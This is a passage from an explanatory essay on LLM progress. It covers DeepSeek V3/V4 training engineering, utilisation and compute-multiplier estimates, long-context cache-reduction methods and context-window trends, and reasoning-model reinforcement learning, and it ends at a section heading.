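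Numerical errors can build up until the loss suddenly jumps, which engineers call a loss spike. Sometimes the model recovers by itself. If it doesn't, the developer has to return to a saved copy and repeat the work, or abandon the run. V3's training run had no spike that required either.

DeepSeek's next generation was less stable in training than V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes V4-Pro, a larger model with 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active for each token, trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is about 10^25 FLOP, three times as much as V3. The training loss spiked, and going back to a saved copy of the model helped only until the spikes returned. The engineers traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse.

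DeepSeek found two remedies for loss spikes. One caps extreme values. The other, Anticipatory Routing, uses a slightly older copy of the weights to choose the experts, so that the router and the rest of the network no longer change together. It adds about 20% to the running time, so the software switches it on only after a spike and turns it off again later. DeepSeek says it has no full theoretical explanation of why either remedy works.

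A change meant to improve the model also caused instability. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer adds its output to a signal that runs through the whole network. V4 carries four parallel versions of this signal and mixes them at every layer. If the mixing enlarged the signal by just 10% per layer, it would grow more than 300-fold over V4-Pro's 61 layers. DeepSeek found that an earlier form of the method often became unstable from this kind of growth. It solved the problem by requiring the mixing matrix to have no negative entries and every row and column to add up to one, which prevents the mixing from enlarging the signal.

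### Other changes between V3 and V4

V4 still uses pipelines, experts and low-precision arithmetic, but DeepSeek reworked all three. DeepSeek dropped the four-machine limit on routing and now processes the experts in small waves. While the chips compute one wave, the network delivers data for the next. In tests that ran finished models, the overlapped version was 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the overlap.

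*DeepSeek-V4* also works out how fast the network has to be. For each token and expert, a chip performs 6hd operations and exchanges 3h bytes, where h is the length of the list of numbers that represents the token and d is the width of the expert. The ratio is

6hd ÷ 3h = 2d = 6,144 operations per byte

so each gigabyte per second of network speed can hide the communication for about 6.1 trillion operations per second. Beyond that point, a faster network brings no benefit. But a new chip that computes twice as fast needs twice the network speed, or engineers have to cut the traffic again. This is one reason why the work never ends.

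Even a better learning algorithm can require new engineering to work at scale. DeepSeek's V4 uses Muon, a newer rule for adjusting the weights, because models learn faster and more stably with it than with AdamW, which V3's generation used. Muon needs each weight matrix whole, but the standard way of saving memory splits matrices across many chips. So DeepSeek had to write a new scheme for distributing whole matrices before it could use Muon at this size.

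V4 reduces its expert weights to 4 bits in the last phase of training. This saves memory but doesn't raise the peak speed of the calculation on current chips. DeepSeek says future chips could make the calculation a third more efficient.

### Hardware failure

In the usual form of training, all chips have to finish a step before any can start the next, so a single broken chip can stop the run. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 2,048 chips has a failure about every 21 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 has one about every 26 minutes. Frequent saved copies of the model limit how much work is lost, but saving and restarting also take time.

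A broken chip can be hard to tell from a software bug or a flaw in the method, so V4's software always adds numbers in the same order and gives results that match to the last bit. Engineers can then repeat a suspicious step exactly and look for the cause. The part of DeepSeek's system that generates practice answers in later training can also survive interruptions.

### Utilisation and double counting

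This engineering work hardly shows in FLOP utilisation, the usual measure of success. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imagines a company with 60% utilisation that buys more chips. The larger cluster has new communication problems, and utilisation drops to 40%. The company's engineers then bring it back to 60%.

| | Chips | Utilisation | Equivalent in fully used chips |
|---|---|---|---|
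| Old cluster | 10,000 | 60% | 6,000 |
| New cluster at first | 30,000 | 40% | 12,000 |
| New cluster after the engineering work | 30,000 | 60% | 18,000 |

The engineers raised useful compute by a factor of 1.5. Without them, the company would have got only twice the compute from three times the chips. A forecaster who multiplies threefold growth in compute by a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain gets 4.5, but useful compute has only tripled. This counts the engineers' gain twice, because the threefold figure is already based on utilisation staying at 60%. The forecaster can split the threefold increase into a factor of 2 from the chips and 1.5 from the engineering, or credit all of it to the chips.

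Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with low-precision arithmetic. Byrnes's second example is a company that buys chips supporting shorter numbers and then adapts its training software to use them. If the forecaster has already counted the chips' higher speed in the hardware trend, the software work is not a further gain. V4's 4-bit weights would be another example if future chips deliver the extra speed.

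Real runs seem to fit the view that it takes hard work just to keep utilisation constant as runs grow. One of Byrnes's readers listed 46% utilisation for Google's PaLM on about 6,000 chips in 2022, 38 to 43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 on 16,000 in 2024, and 39% for Llama 4 on 32,000 in 2025. The reader said an AI model wrote most of that comment, so the list is weak evidence. For DeepSeek-V3, the published figures imply about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip, which is roughly a third of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic but only a sixth of its peak in 8-bit. Utilisation figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same peak.

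Such gains are also limited, since no cluster can exceed 100% utilisation and no number can be stored in less than one bit. Byrnes thinks optimisation can bring perhaps a twentyfold gain over a careless first version, and a threefold gain some months later, when the easy improvements are gone. He doesn't believe efficiency can keep multiplying year after year.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

In a 2025 essay, Amodei called compute-efficiency gains "compute multipliers". He wrote that every leading company regularly finds small gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and rarely 10x. He guessed that together they increase efficiency about fourfold a year.

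Byrnes objects that a fourfold gain each year would compound to about 16,000-fold over the roughly seven years that researchers had been working on Transformer language models. Even on a cautious reading, he thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold. Byrnes estimates that the core algorithm has improved only tenfold since the Transformer. Long-context methods and better data add something, but he doubts that they fill the gap, and there is a limit to what optimisations can add. He suspects that Amodei counts recovered utilisation and new chip features as algorithmic progress.

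In the best reply, a reader pointed out that Amodei gave fourfold as the rate "today". Amodei had started from the 1.68-fold a year that OpenAI measured for image recognition. If the rate rose smoothly from 1.68 to 4 over seven years, the total improvement would be about 800-fold. Byrnes accepted the correction to his wording but doubted that progress had sped up so much, because easy improvements were more plentiful in 2020. The reader answered that far more researchers now work on the problem.

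Another possible explanation is that Amodei's fourfold figure includes cheaper hardware. Just before giving it, he remarks that the older estimate left out hardware and how efficiently models run on it. If the figure does include cheaper hardware, at the 30% a year that Byrnes uses, about 3.1-fold a year remains for everything else, which is close to the usual estimate of algorithmic progress. Multiplying Amodei's figure by a separate trend for chip prices would then count that trend twice. He doesn't make clear whether the figure includes hardware, so the essay is poor evidence for a rate of purely algorithmic progress.

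### The 600-fold fall in the cost of GPT-2

Karpathy's nanochat project provides a check on actual spending, since it matched GPT-2 for about a 600th of the original cost. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours, while Karpathy used eight H100s for three hours. Byrnes stresses that his division of the saving into four factors is a guess. The yearly rates below are the seventh roots of those factors.

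| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Growth per year | What supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 1.29 | Epoch AI's estimate that a dollar buys 30% more FLOP each year |
| Core learning algorithm | 5 | 1.26 | His estimate of under tenfold since 2018 |
| Optimisations | 2.5 | 1.14 | General plausibility |
| Better data | 8 | 1.35 | Selected educational pages in place of pages linked from Reddit |
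| Total | 600 | 2.5 | Karpathy's figures for the two costs |

An outside estimate supports the hardware factor, which leaves a factor of 100 for the other three. Giving the algorithm 10 and data 4 would fit just as well as Byrnes's division. The experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website lends Byrnes's guess some support, because better data also brought larger gains than better recipes there. But the experiment's combined gain was only 15-fold, while Byrnes's 8 and 5 multiply to 40.

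Excluding hardware's contribution, the cost fell about 1.9-fold a year, well short of Amodei's figure of four. The comparison can't refute his figure, though, because it concerns a model of GPT-2's ability, and improvements that help mainly in very large runs would contribute little at that size.

### Has such work ever been the binding limit?

Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 requires dividing it among many chips, but engineers had working methods for this years before V3. V3's refinements mostly saved money. If computation and communication take equally long, doing them at the same time at most doubles the speed, and 8-bit arithmetic at most doubles it again. DeepSeek puts the cost of the whole training at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and leaving out earlier research and experiments. Without either improvement, it might have paid up to $22 million and trained for seven months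 instead of two. That would have hurt a small company, but richer companies were already spending more.

Instability is more serious because a run that keeps diverging is useless no matter how many chips the developer adds. V4's engineers had to find a way to stop it before they could finish the model as designed, though they could probably have switched to a more conservative design that performed somewhat worse.

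The best evidence from the frontier concerns GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) calls it the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". In April 2025, OpenAI published a recorded discussion with some of the staff who trained the model. Glenn Lockwood's page *GPT 4.5* reproduces long excerpts from an automatic transcript of that discussion.

Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that the team could not have trained GPT-4.5 with the same software as GPT-4. No single cluster had enough compute, so the team spread the run over several. Training began well below the expected speed, and the projected time to completion was at one point about two years. It fell as the team fixed problems during the run, so for a time engineering limited how soon the run could finish. The team kept looking for one bug even though it caused a crash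 only once in every hundred or thousand steps and would have been easy to ignore.

Tootoonchian's top priority for the next tenfold increase in scale was fault tolerance. He wanted the network to work around its own faults without the training software handling them, because the team had barely managed to keep GPT-4.5's run going on the old system.

His colleagues named data as a different limit. Compute had been the main constraint up to GPT-4, but with GPT-4.5 the team was "much more data bound" for some kinds of data. More chips help less when there is no more good text to train on, and the remaining option is to learn more from each token. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-made summary of the recording, quotes the view that the Transformer uses data very well but can gain only a limited depth of insight from it. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training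 GPT-4.5*, the speakers put the gap in data efficiency between language models and humans at about 100,000-fold.

The staff expected data efficiency to improve in small steps, "10% here, 20% there". If gains of 15% multiplied, a tenfold improvement would take about 17 of them, and closing a 100,000-fold gap would take more than 80. The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that such gains combine to less than their product. A larger jump in data efficiency might therefore need a new method, and nobody in the excerpts claimed to have one.

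The run succeeded technically, but its commercial return was disappointing. GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much as OpenAI's existing model GPT-4o for input and ten times as much for output. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) said companies were looking for other ways to improve their models because of enormous costs, scarce good data and diminishing returns.

OpenAI soon found a cheaper way to improve its models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that GPT-4.5 took around $200 million of initial training and $2 million of later training. With newer methods for the later training, the same $2 million could bring a model with only $20 million of initial training to the same overall performance. OpenAI could therefore build a model that was better for many purposes without a larger run. This made the difficulty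 of running bigger clusters matter less, though Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary.

Later systems may also need less of the communication between parts that makes the engineering so hard. One participant in OpenAI's discussion predicted that ten million chips would one day work on a single AI system, but that not all of its parts would need to communicate with each other.

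## Making the context window longer

Engineering that makes computation more efficient can also change what a finished model can do. In 2018, OpenAI's GPT-1 could process 512 tokens at once, roughly a page of text. By June 2026, thirteen models accepted a million tokens or more. Most of the methods behind this growth are low-level savings in computation or memory, but together they let models work with far more information at once. Researchers at Epoch AI think context windows could one day hold months of experience.

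### What a long context costs

A Transformer layer runs many copies of attention, called heads, side by side. Each head has its own queries, keys and values, and compares queries with keys n(n + 1)/2 times for a text of n tokens. That is about 500,000 comparisons for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million, so a text a thousand times as long needs about a million times as many.

The rest of the model does a fixed amount of work per token, about two operations for each weight in use. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the additional work for attention as

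operations per token = 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

where d_k and d_v are the lengths of a key and a value. Take a model with 70 billion weights, 80 layers, 64 heads per layer, and keys and values of 128 numbers each. For every new token, the weights cost 140 billion operations, and attention costs 2.6 million for each token already in the context. Attention overtakes the weights at about 53,000 tokens. At a million tokens, it takes nearly 19 times as much computation as they do.

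Long contexts also take up memory. When a user sends a prompt, the model first processes all its tokens in parallel, which engineers call prefill. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the earlier ones. Recomputing them at every step would be wasteful, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. Its size is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

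The 2 at the front is for one key and one value. With 2 bytes per number, the example model needs 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 2.6 MB, per token. A million tokens for a single user take 2.6 TB, which would fill the memory of about 33 of the H800 chips that DeepSeek used.

The chips also have to read the whole cache for every token they generate. Epoch bases its calculations on a rack of 72 NVIDIA chips that holds 13.4 TB in fast memory and can move 576 TB a second. Such a rack could store five of these caches, one per user, but even at full speed it would generate only about 220 tokens a second in total.

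Epoch AI also estimated how input length affects the world's capacity to serve AI models. It assumed that all the GB200 and GB300 chips NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025 were running Kimi K2.6, a leading open model. The chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million if each had 128,000. Making inputs 16 times as long therefore cuts output 40-fold. Having more text to process per answer would by itself cut output 16-fold. Most of the remaining factor of 2.5 arises because attention uses more computing resources per token as inputs get longer.

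### Storing fewer keys and values

The simplest way to shrink the cache is to let heads share its contents. In multi-query attention, a method from 2019, every head keeps its own queries, but all the heads in a layer use one set of keys and values. This divides the example model's cache by 64, to 41 GB for a million tokens. The model gets somewhat worse, because the heads in each layer now search the same keys. According to Josephson, researchers first tested the method mainly on small models, where memory was hardly a constraint, so its value was not obvious. Google's PaLM and other large models later used it.

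Grouped-query attention is a compromise that divides the heads into groups, each sharing one set of keys and values. With eight groups, the example model needs 0.33 TB for a million tokens, an eighth of the original amount, and loses less quality than it would with a single shared set.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model in 2024, stores one fairly short list of numbers per token, from which the model can reconstruct separate keys and values for every head. Kimi K2.6 uses the method, and Epoch's figures imply a cache of about 35 KB per token, or 35 GB for a million tokens. Reconstructing all the keys at every step would take too long, so the software builds the reconstruction into the queries and compares them directly with the stored lists. Each list has about 512 numbers, compared with 128 in an ordinary key, so generating a token takes roughly four times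 as many attention operations. The extra computation is usually worthwhile, because during generation the chips spend more time waiting for memory than calculating. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* concludes that grouped-query and latent attention recovered most of the quality that multi-query attention had lost, while keeping the cache small.

A model with a small cache can still perform poorly on long texts. Training on long texts takes a lot of compute, so developers train mostly on short ones, and the model then fails at positions beyond those in its training. Rotary position encoding, the usual method, represents a position by rotating pairs of numbers in the query and key. Far into a long text, some of these rotations reach angles that never occurred in training. YaRN, a technique from 2023, slows down the rotations that encode long distances, so that their angles stay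 within the range covered in training. It leaves the fast rotations almost unchanged because they distinguish neighbouring words. The adjusted model is only approximately right and still needs some training on long texts, but much less than it would without YaRN. This saves training compute but doesn't shrink the cache.

### Reading only part of the context

These methods still compare each new token with every earlier one. Sparse attention makes fewer comparisons because the model reads only a selection of the earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* combines it with compression. In some layers, the model merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. A small scoring network, the indexer, rates the merged entries for each new token, and the attention operation processes only those with the best ratings. Other layers compress the text much more heavily and read all the compressed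 entries. In the smaller version, V4-Flash, 21 layers select 512 entries each and 20 layers read a cache compressed 128 to 1, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). For a million tokens, each of those 20 layers reads about 7,800 entries. Every layer also reads the most recent tokens, which usually matter most, in uncompressed form.

At a million tokens, the larger V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2, DeepSeek's previous model, needed. V4's cache is about 2% of the size of one for grouped-query attention with eight groups.

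*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) groups the ways to shrink the cache into three kinds, whose savings multiply. A developer can make each entry smaller, store fewer entries per text, or have several layers share the same entries. V4.1-Flash does all three and stores most of the cache in 4-bit numbers. It needs 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than DeepSeek's first model, plus a fixed amount for the most recent text.

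The remaining obstacle was that the indexer still had to rate the whole text in many layers. In the half of V4.1-Flash that generates the answer, one layer now rates the whole text and picks a pool of candidates (for example, 16,384 positions), and later layers search only that pool. When the context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the computation per generated token rises by only a quarter. Most of the prompt also passes through only half the layers, which nearly halves the computation needed for prefill.

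DeepSeek calls the loss of quality from the 4-bit cache "marginal". Outsiders can't easily check this by comparing the finished models. V4.1-Flash does better than V4-Flash on most benchmarks, but it has almost twice as many weights and DeepSeek trained it on 45 trillion tokens instead of 32 trillion. These advantages could hide a loss caused by compression. A loss would be most likely in tasks that depend on a small detail, because the model can't use an entry that the indexer didn't select.

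Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a state of fixed size, which it carries from token to token like an LSTM. Memory therefore stays constant, and computation grows only in proportion to length. *Learning Long Context at Inference* reports a test at 128,000 tokens in which two designs of this kind, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, scored 7%, while a Transformer with full attention scored 99%. At that length, the Transformer took about 9 seconds to begin its answer, and the other two took about 3 seconds. At 8,000 tokens, the Transformer was faster. Models with linear attention usually keep full attention in some layers so that exact details remain available.

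| Method | Cache for a million tokens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention, example model | 2.6 TB | Memory and computation |
| Grouped-query, eight groups, example model | 0.33 TB | Small loss of quality |
| Multi-query, example model | 41 GB | Larger loss of quality |
| Latent attention, Kimi K2.6 | 35 GB | About four times the attention computation in generation |
| Compressed and sparse, V4.1-Flash | 0.9 GB | "Marginal" loss, by DeepSeek's account |
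| Linear attention | Fixed size | Poor recall of details |

The real models differ from the example in size and precision, so the table shows only the order of magnitude of each saving.

These methods fall between the two kinds of progress. With full attention, a million-token context for one user would occupy a fifth of a rack, which is expensive but possible, so the newer methods only made it cheaper. A context of ten billion tokens would need 26,000 TB, or nearly 2,000 racks, and nobody would realistically pay for that. At 890 bytes per token, it would fit into one rack. At that length, the same savings could supply a higher-level innovation, if a model can use so much text.

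Standard estimates of algorithmic progress mostly miss this work. A reply in the discussion thread *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* points out that the studies by Gundlach's and Ho's teams cover innovations only up to mid-2023, before latent attention appeared.

### How fast context windows have grown

Rickard's *The Context Length Observation* lists the context windows of OpenAI's models, which grew from 512 tokens in 2018 to 2,048 with GPT-3 in 2020. GPT-4 started with 8,192 in 2023 and later reached 128,000. He describes this growth as doubling about once a year.

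Epoch AI found that the longest context windows grew much faster after mid-2023, by about thirtyfold a year, with a 90% range of 10- to 50-fold. It collected 123 models and fitted the trend to those whose windows were among the ten longest at their release. The data end in June 2025.

This trend probably overstates growth because it starts too low. The collection begins in May 2023, and for the first few months almost any model ranked among the ten with the longest context windows, including two with only 4,000 tokens. The record rose from 100,000 tokens with Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023 to 10 million with Meta's Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, or about fourteenfold a year.

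Nobody seems to have published a newer estimate, but growth has clearly slowed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro offered a million tokens in 2025, and at thirtyfold growth a year, comparable models would have reached 30 million by mid-2026. Morph's *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)* (2026), a software vendor's overview from June, lists a maximum of 10 million, and most of the leading models it names have about a million. V4.1-Flash, released three months later, also has a limit of a million tokens.

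Long contexts have become more common and cheaper. In March 2026, Anthropic stopped charging extra for long prompts to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, according to Willison's blog. Google still charged more above 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI above 272,000. At the list prices Morph collected, filling a million-token window cost from $0.14 with DeepSeek V4 Flash to $10 with Claude Fable 5.

### Advertised and usable length

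A developer can advertise any context length that the software accepts, even if the model uses it poorly. Models tend to find information at the beginning or end of a long text more reliably than in the middle, as Zhang discusses on a personal blog. To measure usable length, Epoch AI combined two tests. Fiction.liveBench consists of questions about the plot of long stories. In MRCR, the model must reproduce a particular one of the similar passages hidden in a long conversation. Epoch used the version with one distracting passage besides the correct one. For each model, Epoch fitted a line to accuracy at different lengths and calculated the length at which the line would fall to 80%.

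| Model | Release | Advertised tokens | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1 million | 2,400 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200,000 | 2,500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 |

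GPT-4.1 had the largest context window of the models compared, but it did worst. OpenAI released o3 within days of GPT-4.1, and o3 handled inputs 50 times as long as GPT-4.1 could, with a window only a fifth the size. OpenAI had trained o3, but not GPT-4.1, to reason at length before answering. Better use of a long context can therefore come from training as well as from the design of attention.

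By this measure, usable length grew about 3,000-fold a year, though the 90% range runs from 200 to 20,000 and the data cover less than a year. Fiction.liveBench goes up to only 192,000 tokens, so the highest value, 877,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is a doubtful extrapolation well beyond the measurements. In a harder version of MRCR, with seven distracting passages, the same model stayed above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. Usable length depends on the task as well as the model, so a single number for a model can mislead.

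Models from 2026 do much better at full length. *DeepSeek-V4* reports scores at a million tokens on MRCR and on CorpusQA, a test of questions about a large collection of documents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92.9 on MRCR and 71.7 on CorpusQA, V4-Pro scored 83.5 and 62.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 76.3 and 53.8. DeepSeek ran all three models under the same conditions. It had an interest in the result, but its own model came second. All three models scored more than 20 points lower on CorpusQA. The two tests are scored differently, so the gap is only weak evidence that combining information from many places is still harder than finding one passage.

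Long windows also seem to help with practical work. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on computer tasks by rewarding successful attempts. When DeepSeek raised the maximum context to a million tokens, scores kept rising on very long tasks such as those in Terminal-Bench 3.0.

### Could a long enough context replace learning?

An Epoch AI essay on long contexts argues that they could provide continual learning, which means acquiring lasting knowledge and skill after deployment. Language models can already learn from examples and corrections in their context window without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. But they lose what they learned when the window fills up or the conversation ends. If the window held months of work, the model could keep using everything it had seen, much as an employee does. Agents today mostly rely on notes and summaries of earlier work, whereas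 a very long context could keep the original record. Some researchers would rather store experience in the weights.

How many tokens this takes depends mainly on what the record contains. Epoch assumes 250 tokens per screenshot and two screenshots a second, or 500 tokens per second of computer use. At that rate, a million tokens cover about half an hour, ten million cover nearly six hours, and ten billion cover about eight months of continuous recording, day and night. Someone who works eight hours a day would need almost 700 working days, or nearly three years, to fill ten billion tokens.

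Text is far more compact. Epoch imagines a person who reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech. At 125 words a minute, that is 45,000 words of thinking, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day, or roughly 35 million for a year of 360 days and 25 million for 250 working days. Epoch notes that people can often think faster than they talk. A written record also leaves out whatever they only saw.

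Combining these budgets with the cache sizes shows how much difference the newer methods make.

| Record | Tokens | Grouped-query, example model | At V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour of screenshots | 1 million | 0.33 TB | 0.9 GB |
| A year of text and speech | 35 million | 11 TB | 31 GB |
| Eight months of continuous screenshots | 10 billion | 3,300 TB | 8.9 TB |

At V4.1-Flash's rate, the cache for a year of text and speech would fit in the memory of a single H800, so memory capacity no longer rules out the more modest version of Epoch's proposal. However, nobody has shown that the model works beyond a million tokens.

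The model also has to read the record at least once, which at the list prices Morph collected would cost between $5 and $350 for 35 million tokens, and between $1,400 and $100,000 for ten billion. These figures assume that the price per token stays the same as the input gets longer. With full attention it would rise, because an input 35 times as long needs about 1,200 times as many comparisons. Google had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 10 million tokens but, according to Epoch AI, decided not to release it because it was too expensive to run.

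A company that stores the cache can avoid paying to process the same text again, so a long record becomes more affordable for an assistant in daily use. But demand for AI computation may keep prices high. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI estimates that the number of tokens users want grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them from a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold. It expects shortages to affect long contexts most. Sparse attention makes long contexts cheaper, but other users will compete for the same chips.

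Longer tasks also slow the research needed to find out which methods work. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI, says that experiments were easy when models answered at once and become much harder when models take three hours. Researchers can run many experiments in parallel, but they often need the results of one round to plan the next. If a task takes a month, they can run at most twelve successive rounds a year. Brown calls this "the strongest case for long timelines".

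The objection applies more to doing long tasks than to remembering them. A model can read the record of a past year in much less than a year, so researchers can test recall fairly quickly on existing records. They have to wait only to find out whether a model that works for months makes better decisions because of what it remembers. Any method of continual learning would have this problem, including one that changes the weights.

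Experienced workers have tacit knowledge that they can't easily put into words, such as when a result looks wrong or which colleague to ask. A short text summary will lose much of this. Epoch replies that a window thousands of times larger needs much less summarising. The model could also use idle time to go through its recent experience and connect it with what it already has, and training could make it better at this. If text is the wrong format, developers could train a key-value cache directly to store knowledge more densely than words do.

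These are proposals, and tests of long contexts offer only weak evidence for them. MRCR shows that a model can find a passage among a million tokens. Getting better at a job means drawing a general lesson from many passages that don't state it, then applying it to a new case. Without that ability, a model could keep a perfect record of its first year and still work no better than a newcomer who had access to the same record.

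A longer record can even make a model perform worse. On Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a small vending-machine business, they sometimes lost track of what they were doing and lost a lot of money well before their context windows were full. Users also report that models give too much weight to earlier mistakes in a long conversation, so starting a new one works better. Epoch wrote this in 2025. Scores at a million tokens have improved since then, but they don't directly measure this weakness.

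A context window of any size can hold only what somebody has recorded. An employee also learns from corridor conversations and from watching how others react. Epoch acknowledges that companies would have to digitise far more of their daily work and share it with the model.

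## Training models to reason at length

A context window holds the model's own writing as well as the user's documents. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, developers have trained models to use that space to work through a problem before answering, often for thousands of tokens. This is the best recent test of how higher-level innovations come about, because there are benchmark results from before and after the change.

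### Learning from checkable answers

Developers train models to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to how well its attempts turn out. They start with problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with a set of tests. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and the software scores them. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, and the cycle repeats with the adjusted model.

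OpenAI did not explain in detail how it had trained o1. DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025 in its paper on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3. For every problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and each attempt counts in training according to

weight of an attempt = (its score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 20 tries has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but the chance falls to 1.6% for a model that solves it once in a thousand tries. The method therefore needs a model that is already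 fairly capable.

Attempts that checked a result or started again after a dead end succeeded more often on hard problems, so they became more common, and the average attempt grew to thousands of tokens even though the score didn't reward length. On AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from about 16% to over 70%. This first version's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched languages midway. For the final R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, and later added tasks without checkable answers.

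### The faster trend since 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 benchmarks into a single score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two connected straight lines to the best scores from December 2021 to December 2025. The slope rises in April 2024 from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, which Epoch describes as a 90% acceleration.

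This fit is based on only 17 record-setting models. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also did not test whether a gradually steepening curve would fit equally well. Using data into the summer of 2026, Epoch finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among models without reasoning training.

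METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled human and still be completed by the model at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, o1-preview had a horizon of 22 minutes in September 2024, and o3 had one of 91 minutes seven months later. That is a doubling every three and a half months, although the uncertainty interval for o3 alone runs from 46 to 163 minutes.

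Estimates of how much the trend sped up differ. Rob Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode from July, says the doubling time fell from seven months to four around the middle of 2024, which raised growth from about 3.3-fold a year to eightfold. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the later rate at tenfold a year. METR's own *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, or 17-fold growth a year. Epoch AI found a speed-up of only 40%, starting in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

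The newest measurements can't show whether time horizons are still growing at the same pace. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns on the same page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Even the reliable values describe a narrow kind of work. The tasks are mostly well-specified programming, machine learning and security problems, and the people timed on them had never seen the code before. Wiblin thinks someone familiar with the code might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. He also cites METR's rule of thumb that, of the tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always succeeds at a third, sometimes at another third, and never at the rest, so trying again helps only with the middle third.

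### Timing and cause

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight possible trend curves by how well they predicted later results from earlier ones. On three of four measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well. In the same months, developers also used more reinforcement learning generally and let models use more computation on each answer.

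The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. Progress in other areas may have sped up less.

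The timing of the speedup also matches the release of reasoning models imperfectly. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, another LessWrong post, places the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, at least six months before o1-preview, and finds several non-reasoning models on it. Epoch's index shows a similar pattern. The best non-reasoning score rose only from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then reached 137.6 with GPT-4.5 a year later. The average gain of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with a gain of 11 points the next.

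DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner test because V3 and R1 share a base model. V3 scored 133.1 on Epoch's index, and R1, released less than a month later, scored 139.7. The 6.6-point difference is about a year's progress at the average rate for non-reasoning models. This may understate the effect of reasoning training, since DeepSeek had already used outputs from an early R1 in V3's later training. Reasoning training clearly improves models a lot, but something else had probably begun to speed up progress before it was introduced.

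### A slow arrival or a small bend?

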